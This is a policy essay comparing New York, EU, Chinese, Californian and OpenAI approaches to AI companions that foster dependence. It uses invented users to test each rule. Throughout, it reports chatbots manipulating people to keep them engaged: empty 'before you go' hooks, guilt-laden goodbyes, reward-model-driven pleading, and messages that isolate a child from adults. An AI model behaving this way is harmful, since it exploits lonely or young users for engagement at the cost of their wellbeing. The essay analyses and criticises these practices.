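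Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may be more useful. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions rated it five points colder, although they sent slightly more messages than people who saw no label. A companion app could tell users that it selects replies to keep them chatting. Chai could truthfully have said this about its 2023 reward model, even though nobody at the company had written a manipulative line. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that companies could mislead people about their purposes, so they recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit. The effect on attachment is unknown and might fade after users have seen the notice many times.

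### Six weeks of lawful messages

Content rules work best against harms that one message can cause. A regulator can test for these harms without a theory of what makes a relationship good. It can pose as a twelve-year-old to see whether a companion produces sexual images, or type a suicidal message to see whether it refers the user to help.

The same rules would do very little for Ella, the invented ten-year-old who came to rely on a companion over six weeks. In New York, she would see up to 42 notices, one a day, that she wasn't talking to a human. In California, the company would have to tell her that she was talking to AI if it knew she was a child, but her ten-minute chats would never trigger a break reminder. She never mentioned suicide, and the companion produced nothing sexual or violent, so nothing would trigger the crisis protocols or Australia's filters. In the EU, the company would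 have to make sure she knew the companion was AI. The company could comply with all four laws while Ella turned down invitations and stopped confiding in her mother. Some of the newer state rules on manipulative engagement with minors might cover a few of the companion's messages, but those rules go beyond disclosure, harmful content and age.

A stricter list of forbidden messages wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still judge each message separately. Nguyen and colleagues found that users expressed dependence after telling the chatbot about their problems and receiving support. Lawmakers could hardly forbid either step, because both also happen when a companion helps someone through a bad week.

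## Rules that forbid particular relationship behaviours

Some lawmakers have written relational rules, which govern how a chatbot behaves in a relationship or how that relationship affects the user. New York has forbidden companies from giving minors a companion that expresses feelings, flatters them or brings up what they confided in earlier conversations. The European Commission has proposed a broader rule against designs that are likely to make children emotionally dependent. Several other American states require companies to take steps against the manipulation of minors.

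These rules would treat the same conversation very differently. Suppose that Ella, the ten-year-old from the earlier example, receives six messages on different days:

- The lunch question: "You said lunch was lonely yesterday. Was today better?"
- The greeting: "I missed you today!"
- The invitation: "If they don't understand, come and talk to me."
- The hook: "Before you go, I want to say one more thing."
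- The praise: "I'm proud of you."
- The allergy warning: "Leave out the satay sauce, because you're allergic to peanuts."

The hook comes from the Jessie experiment, and in both cases the companion has nothing in particular to say. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, has raised the praise and the peanut allergy as examples in discussing New York's law. Ella mentioned her allergy a week before the warning.

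### New York's twelve "unsafe" features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law's text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not provide to minors. Two resemble older content rules. They cover sexually explicit material and the encouragement of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. Seven others deal with how the companion relates to the child:

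| Feature | What the companion may not do | Messages it seems to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emotion | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Greeting, praise |
| Implied relationship | State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or act as an authority figure | Invitation |
| Opinions and appeals | Present something as its own opinion or make an emotional appeal, even if the user asks | Praise |
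| Flattery | Flatter the user or behave sycophantically | Possibly the praise |
| Unsolicited emotional questions | Raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote | Lunch question |
| Old disclosures | Use health or personal information that is over twelve hours old or from an earlier session | Lunch question, allergy warning |
| Isolation | Encourage secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults | Possibly the invitation |

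The last three prohibitions cover deception about the chatbot being a machine, outputs that put engagement ahead of the companion's safety guardrails, and anything else the state's attorney general bans by regulation because it simulates companionship or deceives minors.

Despite its title, the law covers much more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system that people can write or speak to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT. An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, referred to chatbots instead of companions. The Business Council (2026), which represents New York employers, objected that the bill's definition covered homework tutors, language-learning apps, coding assistants and shopping assistants, and argued that none of these pose the harms the bill was meant to address. The final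 law exempts customer service bots and tools for research, technical help or efficiency, but only if they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts businesses' internal tools.

The Business Council has a reasonable objection about shopping assistants, but a narrower definition would do more harm because it could exclude the general-purpose assistants that many people use for companionship. Under S9051B, ChatGPT doesn't qualify for exemption as a productivity tool because it will talk about almost anything.

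The ban also covers everyone whose age the company hasn't checked. A company may provide the listed features only after an approved check indicates that the user is an adult, and a self-reported date of birth isn't enough. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks are in force, the company must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. A 70-year-old widower who refuses the check will get the same restricted chatbot as Ella. If a proper check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the company can provide the unrestricted chatbot, apparently without liability, because the law counts users as minors only when the company actually knows that they are.

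The new law comes close to abolishing companions for minors. It forbids the unprompted emotional questions and much of the memory that New York's 2025 law treats as defining features of a companion. Hochul fairly described the result when she said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Ella could still tell the chatbot about her day and get a kind reply, but it couldn't ask her, unprompted, about the previous day.

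The law is much harder to apply to the hook, which doesn't flatter Ella or use anything she has confided. A strict regulator might treat "I want to say" as a claim to have human wishes, but the company could change the line to "One more thing before you go". The provision on engagement applies only when an output overrides a safety guardrail, and a company may have no guardrail about letting children leave. So although the law already appears to forbid a chatbot to say it is proud of a child, the hook might remain lawful until the attorney general adds it to the list, even though it prolonged conversations more than any other tactic in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

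### Vague words and single outputs

"I'm proud of you" expresses a human emotion and arguably an opinion, even if Ella has just asked whether the chatbot is proud of her. The chatbot could instead tell her that she got nine out of ten. It might not be allowed to add that she got six last week, because a test result from an earlier session could count as a personal matter.

The Business Council raised similar objections to the earlier version, complaining that a tutor's praise would count as a personal opinion and that a chatbot couldn't ask "How are you feeling?" A tutor that can discuss only mathematics might be exempt under the final version, but the exemptions don't mention teaching, so its maker would have to argue that tutoring counts as research or technical assistance. Role-play in history lessons isn't exempt either, and a chatbot that answers a pupil's questions as Cleopatra suggests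 that it is a human character.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that the law's terms were broad and somewhat undefined, leaving it "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, called the definitions vague and subjective, and predicted that they would have a chilling effect on AI that benefits young people.

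This objection is much stronger for some features than others. Almost anyone could see that "I missed you today!" claims a human emotion. Flattery and sycophancy are harder to identify because the law doesn't define either word. "Great question!" might be flattery or just a verbal habit, and researchers use "sycophancy" for everything from praise to agreeing with a false belief. Unsolicited emotional questions fall somewhere in between. If a child types "I can't do this any more" and the chatbot asks whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, the question is probably a direct response, but a cautious company might remove it.

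Even very rare mistakes can expose a company to penalties, because it provides an unsafe feature if its companion produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the text doesn't specify whether a violation is one message, one user or one feature. Suppose a service has 200,000 users who are minors or haven't passed an age check, and each receives 50 replies a day. If one reply in 100,000 breaks the rules, the service breaks them 100 times a day. If each forbidden reply counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day.

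Courts may well reject that reading. The law prohibits design features that generate forbidden outputs, so a company could argue that a single forbidden output isn't a feature. The amount is also a maximum, and only the attorney general can bring these cases. Even so, companies will have to decide how their chatbots talk to children before courts settle the question, and the cheapest solution may be a chatbot that is curt with every child.

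The sponsors' published replies focus on the danger to children rather than the wording. Assemblymember Alex Bores said lawmakers had to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that his interactions with ChatGPT caused his suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. At the signing, Hochul described a letter from the mother of a 16-year-old who had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he was suicidal. Senator Kristen Gonzalez said the law puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children" after companies had profited from offering them chatbots.

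These cases strongly support the ban on encouraging suicide, but they support the ban on praise only if a chatbot's friendliness is part of the reason children confide in it and trust its advice. The bill's supporters think it is. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes personification and emotional engagement as ways to simulate companionship. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* says the bill reflects the latest research on companions and their effects on young users.

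The features probably work in combination, but the law forbids each one separately, so it also covers a chatbot that praises a child once and never pretends to be a friend. Requiring a pattern of such messages would have exempted harmless cases but made the law harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have needed many transcripts instead of one. CCIA instead proposed limiting the law to children under 13, which would have excluded the older teenagers whose deaths the law's supporters cite.

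### The EU's proposed test of emotional dependency

The European Commission's approach is closer to the pattern-based alternative. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Roeingh explains that Article 14, which covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots, would require companies to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

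Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply unless the company has established that a user is over 18. Adults who don't prove their age would therefore get a chatbot designed for children, as in New York.

None of the companion's messages to Ella would clearly break this part of Article 14 on its own. A regulator would have to ask whether a companion that says it misses her, invites her to confide in it and is always available is likely to make her dependent. That is a better question than whether it once told her it was proud of her. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. But Article 14 as Roeingh describes it doesn't go that far, because a company could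 still simulate a friendship if it could show the design was unlikely to create dependency.

Whether a design is forbidden depends on what "likely" means. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot and emotional topics together made a possible early sign of dependence more common, but most people never showed it. The warm chatbot would easily pass if "likely" means that most users become dependent, but it might fail if a noticeable increase in risk is enough. The trial studied adults, so a company assessing a product for 10-year-olds would have even less evidence to use. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

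Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training may produce the behaviour that worries the Commission. This gap seems less serious than the uncertainty about dependency. Article 14 covers the system's behaviour, so a company would still be responsible if training with a reward model led its chatbot to plead, even if the company hadn't deliberately designed it to do so.

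Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* gives a further, constitutional explanation for the focus on design. Member states have traditionally judged whether media content is suitable for children, as part of their powers over culture. Features such as notifications and recommendation systems work in much the same way whatever the content, so the Commission can regulate them under the EU's power to create a single market. Design and content are fairly easy to distinguish on a social network, where endless scrolling is separate from the posts. They are harder to distinguish in a companion, because the simulated relationship consists largely of what the chatbot writes, and a message such as "I missed you today!" is both content and part of the design.

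The proposal would also stop companies from automatically activating chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games, or displaying them prominently there. Children under 13 could use chatbots through tools that their parents control. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions how well this would work, using a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI every week, while parents put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI. Ella's mother could switch off the companion, but she would first need to know that it had become a problem, and Ella no longer tells her mother about her bad days.

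Article 14's dependency test may not cover the hook, since the hook can delay a child without simulating any relationship, but another part of the proposal might. Galissaire reports that the KIDS Act's duties for chatbots include measures against potentially addictive designs. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the KIDS Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a broader consumer law, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. An empty promise at every goodbye could be such a design, but a regulator would have to show that it worked through repetition and habit as well as curiosity.

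### What a companion may remember

The KIDS Act and New York's S9051B both restrict memory. S9051B restricts the use of information about health, wellbeing and personal matters, while the KIDS Act would, by default, stop a chatbot from using any information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of them, except where needed for safety. If Ella practised fractions with a chatbot on Monday, S9051B would probably let it continue from the same place on Tuesday, because fractions are not a personal matter. Under the KIDS Act it would have to start again, unless "by default" means that Ella or her mother could switch the memory back on.

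New York's law forbids the use of personal information that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session. The twelve-hour limit has attracted the most attention, and the Business Council called it arbitrary. The session limit will usually be stricter, because the twelve hours matter only when a session stays open that long. If a user closes the app and comes back five minutes later, the companion may already have to disregard what they told it. The law doesn't define a session, so a company could avoid the session limit by keeping one open all day.

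Roeingh quotes the KIDS Act's reason for limiting memory, which is that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. The evidence that memory increases attachment is weak so far, since it had little effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The privacy argument doesn't depend on attachment, but New York's law protects privacy less than Hochul suggested. The law restricts how a companion uses sensitive information about a minor's health but doesn't require the company to delete it, although Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep it. Companies must routinely delete only the information they collect to check users' ages.

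New York's rule has no safety exception, so if Ella mentions her peanut allergy and asks for a recipe a week later, her chatbot apparently isn't allowed to take the allergy into account. She would have to mention it every time, which is a lot to expect of a ten-year-old. The chatbot could presumably use the information if Ella's mother entered it in the settings from her own account, because the rule covers only information that the company acquired from the user.

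Suicidal thoughts pose the same problem with much higher stakes. In Roeingh's example, a child tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in the evening and returns the next day. If the chatbot can't use the earlier conversation, it may miss the significance of an ambiguous message. New York's 2025 law still requires crisis referrals, but S9051B appears to let companies look for warning signs only in the current session. Companies might keep a separate safety system, outside the companion, that retains information from earlier sessions. The attorney general could clarify by regulation whether this is lawful, and it would be sensible to do so before a company deletes a warning sign out of legal caution.

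The KIDS Act avoids this conflict through its safety exception, which would probably also cover the allergy. But a company can't tell in advance which remarks will matter for a child's safety, so the exception gives it a reason to store and analyse all of them, including the sensitive information that the rule is meant to protect. The company could also defend the lunch question as a check on a lonely child's welfare. A narrow exception could miss children whose problems develop slowly, while a broad one would allow most of the memory that makes a companion feel like a friend.

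A better rule might let a companion use what it remembers about a child for the child's benefit, but not to get the child to come back. The companion could then take a child's allergy into account when suggesting a recipe, but could not send a notification mentioning that the child felt lonely yesterday. Regulators could test this by telling a companion about both the allergy and the loneliness and recording when it brought them up.

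### The AI Act's Article 5

The EU already has a law against manipulative AI, and unlike the KIDS Act, it protects adults as well. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. To use it against a companion, a regulator has to establish three elements:

1. Technique: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.
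2. Distortion: the aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour. For manipulative techniques, this means impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have made.
3. Significant harm: this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

The hook might meet two of these conditions. It is deceptive, because the companion has nothing to say, and it may cause Ella to stay when she had decided to leave. But losing three minutes of sleep isn't significant harm. The praise and the allergy warning don't meet the first condition, since neither manipulates her or exploits her age.

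A regulator could build a stronger case from the whole six weeks. Ella is ten, so the company may be exploiting her age, and she has turned down an invitation in order to chat. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, state that harm can accumulate over time, so the regulator wouldn't need to find a single message that was seriously harmful by itself. It would still have to show that the companion, and not her new school, had caused Ella significant harm or was likely to, and the damage might be serious before the regulator had enough evidence.

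The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. Under the recitals, a company needn't have intended to cause harm, but one whose model had learned from romantic fiction to plead could argue that it had never purposefully manipulated anyone. Article 5 also leaves a gap for lonely adults, because it doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability. A recently divorced man would have to show that his loneliness was part of a protected social situation, or rely on the rule about manipulative techniques.

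*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which students at a Sciences Po law clinic produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, found that Article 5 of the AI Act is of limited use against companions because it is unclear how to define the prohibited practices. The report reviewed EU law and tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, also considers existing EU rules insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specific to companions, although the AI Act and other laws might apply.

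One advantage of Article 5 over New York's list is that it allows almost every ordinary kindness by requiring serious harm. The same requirement makes Article 5 a poor tool for preventing dependence, which a regulator would want to stop before anyone was seriously harmed.

### Bans on manipulative engagement in other states

Most of the other American states with companion laws require companies to take reasonable measures against manipulating minors. Tobey and colleagues' examples of such manipulation are offering points or rewards to increase engagement and discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. The daily rewards that Rauh and colleagues found on Linky would be an obvious target. So would a stronger version of the invitation, such as "Don't tell your teacher, tell me."

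A duty to take "reasonable measures" concerns the company's efforts instead of every output. A company that tested its chatbot, corrected the problems and still produced one guilt trip in a million replies would have a good defence. This largely solves the problem of single outputs, but companies then need to know what measures are reasonable. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape how the state enforces its law. Such rules can be more specific than a statute and easier to revise when companies change their tactics. New York's attorney general can also make rules, although the Business Council objected that the power to add features was open-ended.

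Connecticut has a far stricter rule, which bans offering minors a bot that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions. Language models generate text partly at random, and a determined user can get them to produce almost anything. If "capable" covers any reply a model could give, the rule effectively bans AI companions for minors.

Testing couldn't rule out that kind of capability. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, the wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, but even that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%. Courts might read the legal test more sensibly and ask what a bot can be expected to do in normal use. Even then, published audits will make harmful behaviour more foreseeable, and companies may find it harder to claim they didn't expect it.

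California's newer law, SB 1119, also restricts emotional manipulation but relies more on assessments and audits. American courts may have to decide whether free-speech protections limit any of these laws.

On a plain reading, the laws and the KIDS Act proposal would apply to Ella's messages as follows. The last column covers the states that require reasonable measures. In those states, a single message would usually be evidence of a violation, not a violation in itself.

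| Message | New York | KIDS Act proposal | AI Act, Article 5 | Reasonable measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch question | Forbidden | Forbidden by default, unless needed for safety | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Greeting | Forbidden | Depends on the overall design | Allowed unless part of a seriously harmful pattern | Depends on the pattern |
| Invitation | Probably forbidden | Depends on the overall design | Allowed unless part of a seriously harmful pattern | Possibly covered |
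| Hook | Unclear | Possibly covered as addictive design | Allowed unless serious harm is likely | Probably covered |
| Praise | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allergy warning | Forbidden | Probably allowed for safety | Allowed | Allowed |

New York's law produces the clearest results, but its results for the praise and the allergy warning are among the least sensible. The state's attorney general could improve the law considerably by allowing old disclosures to be used for safety and by adding empty promises at goodbyes to its list of forbidden behaviours, and neither change would require anyone to notice that Ella had stopped confiding in her mother.

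## Duties to detect and prevent dependence

A company could obey New York's list and still not notice that Ella had stopped confiding in her mother. Another kind of rule requires companies to look for signs of dependence and respond to them. China requires this by law for users of all ages, California requires part of this for children, and OpenAI follows its own policy.

These duties are hardest to apply to adults. Graham, a hypothetical 58-year-old, lives alone, pays for a companion app and chats with it for four hours every evening. He says it helps. He may be right, but he may also have stopped returning his sister's calls, and the number of hours he spends on the app doesn't show whether either is true.

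### China's measures on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of all 32 articles by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt only if they don't involve such interaction, so a general-purpose assistant can also be covered.

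Four articles deal with dependence:

- Article 8 forbids companies to indulge users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
- Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing addiction a goal of the service. They must also be able to warn users about overreliance and guide them on emotional boundaries.
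- Article 18 requires a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from AI when a company finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent. Everyone must also get a reminder about the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids the company to obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation.

Article 19 deals with goodbyes more directly than any of the American or European rules described so far. It would forbid the hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") if typing "goodnight" counts as asking to leave. But the article seems to be written for more explicit commands, such as closing a window or typing a keyword.

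How Article 8 applies to Graham depends largely on whether it links dependence and damaged relationships with "and" or "or". City-Yuwa's translation uses "and", so the company would break the rule only if his friendships suffered as well. *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, treats the two as alternatives, so inducing dependence would be enough.

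The measures treat adults and minors differently:

| | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Other human-like companions | Allowed | Allowed, with a parent's consent for under-14s |
| Time | Reminder every two hours | The same reminder, plus optional time limits in a "minor mode" |
| Other people's involvement | The company contacts a guardian or emergency contact if the user's life is in danger or they face a serious financial loss | The same, and guardians can also receive risk alerts, block characters and limit spending |

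Graham could therefore keep his companion. He would get a reminder or two each evening. The company would also have to judge whether he was too dependent, which is difficult, and if it decided he was, it would show him a pop-up saying he was talking to AI. He already knows that, so the pop-up would probably do very little. Article 10's guidance on emotional boundaries might do more, but the measures don't specify what it should contain.

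The measures also support some AI companionship. Article 6 encourages companies to develop companions for older people, and Article 15 calls on them to guide older users towards healthy use.

A company must assess the safety of its service when the service launches or changes substantially, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial regulators review the assessments, and app stores must check that companies have done them. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the company handles crises, but Just Security points out that it has no separate category for emotional dependence. A company could complete it thoroughly without finding out whether people like Graham are worse off.

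Fines are small, capped at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in most cases and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. Regulators can also suspend a service, which would worry a large company much more.

### How Chinese companies responded

The largest companies had all removed their custom characters by the day the measures took effect. Tencent removed them from its Yuanbao assistant in June. On 3 July, ByteDance told users of Doubao, which had roughly 345 million monthly users in March, that their characters would stop working on 15 July. A day later, Alibaba announced that Qwen, with about 166 million monthly users, would disable human-like and user-made characters on 10 July, according to The Next Web (2026).

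The measures didn't require the companies to remove the characters for adults. Just Security reports that the companies had to judge for themselves what "sustained emotional interaction" meant, and that all three removed the characters but kept their general-purpose assistants. Removing the characters probably made it easier to argue that the rest of the product was exempt. It also meant the companies didn't have to identify which of several hundred million users were too attached.

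Doubao kept users' conversations readable until 15 October. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* reports that Qwen offered no such archive and neither app let people move a character elsewhere. Article 16 gives users the right to copy their chat histories, but it took effect five days after Qwen disabled the human-like characters.

Some of the users who lost characters had modelled them on dead relatives or partners. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes users who felt an "emotional void". A user named Li told Fortune (2026), "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents". Just Security reports that some parents of young children were relieved. Knox and colleagues warned about the harm of suddenly losing a companion, and here a rule against dependence helped to cause it. Article 20 requires companies to give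 notice before they close a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't, but it sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require them to help users through the change.

It is also unclear how much dependence the removals prevented. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, built for chatting with characters. Smaller companion apps kept running. Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four characters, all tutors, but Just Security found that the mode wasn't on by default under the app's privacy policy, which said only that the app "may" require age checks. Someone who depended on a Doubao character could grieve its loss and then start again with another on Maoxiang.

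In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) support the aim of the measures but criticise their definitions. They would give direct and indirect providers separate duties. They also argue that the measures identify vulnerable people too crudely and should take users' mental state into account. That would suit Graham better than a rule based on age, but the company would have to know more about his mind.

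### California's SB 1119

California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect people under 18. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), combines fixed limits with duties that depend on what the company learns about its own product.

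Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion that children can use, a company must assess the risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce any it finds. It must explain how it tested for each harm and justify using only public benchmarks if it did so. This requirement is sensible because a company could easily train its model to pass a public benchmark.

The assessment covers psychological harm only if the harm is severe, foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". A company that considered only its chatbot's effect on an ordinary child could miss the kind of targeting of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues found. Courts may decide that a reasonable child can be lonely, but the wording leaves this unclear.

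The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from engaging in fourteen behaviours towards children. These include discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging reliance for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The list resembles New York's but avoids two of its worst results. It restricts praise only when it is excessive for the context, although "I'm proud of you" might still count as a claim to have emotions. Its limits on memory do not cover information needed for a child's safety, so the chatbot could remember Ella's peanut allergy.

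By default, a child's companion can't carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications, and it must limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Ella chats for ten minutes at a time, so the time limits wouldn't affect her. But the memory rule would stop her companion from asking about yesterday's lunch, unless the company could call the question a safety measure.

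SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including the break reminders every three hours, and sets no later date for the deletion to take effect. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old protections would apparently end six months before the new ones begin.

Independent audits start later still. Companies that already offer a companion must have their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years, but those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. At its August 2026 rate, Character.AI would take in about $64 million a year, and Sacra's estimate for Chai was about $40 million. The audits would therefore cover OpenAI but probably none of the specialist companion companies. Most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant, so the exemption matters less than it might seem. A larger weakness is that auditors must check whether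 the company has adopted suitable policies, tested its safeguards and followed the rules, but not whether children became less dependent. The company must publish a summary of the results, but the full report is confidential and goes to the attorney general only on request.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. Families can also sue, but they must show serious distress if they sue for emotional harm.

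These protections are meant for children, but they could still affect Graham. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. If the company behind Graham's app applied them to everyone, his companion would stop after two hours each day until the company actually knew he was an adult.

### OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance

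OpenAI's voluntary policy does apply to adults. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what reliance looks like and how the model should respond, then used them to train the model and evaluate its replies. In one example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

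OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. The company warned that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those mistakes would account for two thirds of the 0.15%. The detector could also miss people who never mention their attachment.

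OpenAI reported three reductions in replies that fell short of its standards on reliance:

| Replies tested | Compared with | Judged by | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | GPT-5 as released in August | OpenAI's estimate | About 80% |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | The previous GPT-5 | Automated grader | 94% (from 50% of replies to 3%) |
| 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Clinicians | 42% |

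The clinicians found the smallest improvement, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than the first GPT-5 at avoiding unhealthy reliance. Their judgement is probably the best evidence of the three, because the automated grader applied OpenAI's definitions to a model trained on them. But across reliance, suicide and other mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. All three figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, so we can't tell from them whether users came to rely on it less.

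OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It has since introduced "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI says these cover only self-harm and harm to others so far. Starting with the most dangerous cases makes sense, but emotional reliance also tends to develop over many conversations.

If Graham used ChatGPT, OpenAI's policy wouldn't count his four hours a day as unhealthy reliance by themselves. If he mentioned that he had stopped calling his sister, the model should encourage him to get back in touch. This is milder and more personal than China's pop-up. It is also voluntary. Fraser and colleagues consider the policy the most sophisticated attempt yet to deal with relationship risks, but object that nobody can enforce it and that outsiders can't see how consistently OpenAI applies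 it. The company could also make its results look better by redefining reliance.

### An open-ended duty of care

A duty of care is a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Fraser and colleagues argue that companies that make AI companions should have this duty because they control the relationship and profit from people's reliance. They want the duty to be open-ended, so that a company couldn't satisfy it just by completing a checklist. Specific rules on known risks would remain, and regulators and industry would keep developing guidance together.

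The usual objection to such a duty is that companies wouldn't know what it required. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for detail. They think this pressure turned Britain's planned duty for online platforms into fairly specific rules that protect companies that comply. They would limit the duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness, but leave a full scheme for later.

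American judges sometimes explain reasonableness with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost is lower than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the chance of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that a yearly check-in costs $1 per user and prevents one breakdown, valued at $50,000, for every 10,000 users. The expected benefit is $5 per user, so the company should do it. For dependence, both *P* and *L* are largely guesses. Researchers haven't established how often a companion's design leads to lasting dependence, and there is no accepted dollar value for harms such as losing touch with a sister.

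A company would have to study its users, investigate complaints, and keep records of why it chose one design over another. For Graham, reasonable care might mean occasionally asking him how the chats fit into the rest of his life and letting him set his own limit. The company would probably have done enough if he said the chats helped and nothing suggested otherwise, but probably not if he said he had stopped seeing people and the company responded by offering him a discount on a longer subscription.

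### A duty of loyalty

Fiduciary law requires people who hold power over someone else's affairs, such as trustees and lawyers, to act in that person's interests and not let their own interfere. Fraser and colleagues describe a proposal by Frei and Sparzynski for a similar duty on providers of AI companions. Frei and Sparzynski argue that because users are more vulnerable online, they can legitimately expect providers to act in their best interests.

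A duty of loyalty differs from a duty of care because a company can breach it without hurting anyone. A trustee who secretly profits from a trust has done wrong even if the trust also grows. A company that rewarded its chatbot in training for keeping people typing, whatever their reasons, would commit a similar breach even if no user could prove an injury. A duty of loyalty would spare regulators much of the difficulty of measuring dependence, because they would need the company's training signals and test results rather than evidence about each user's friendships.

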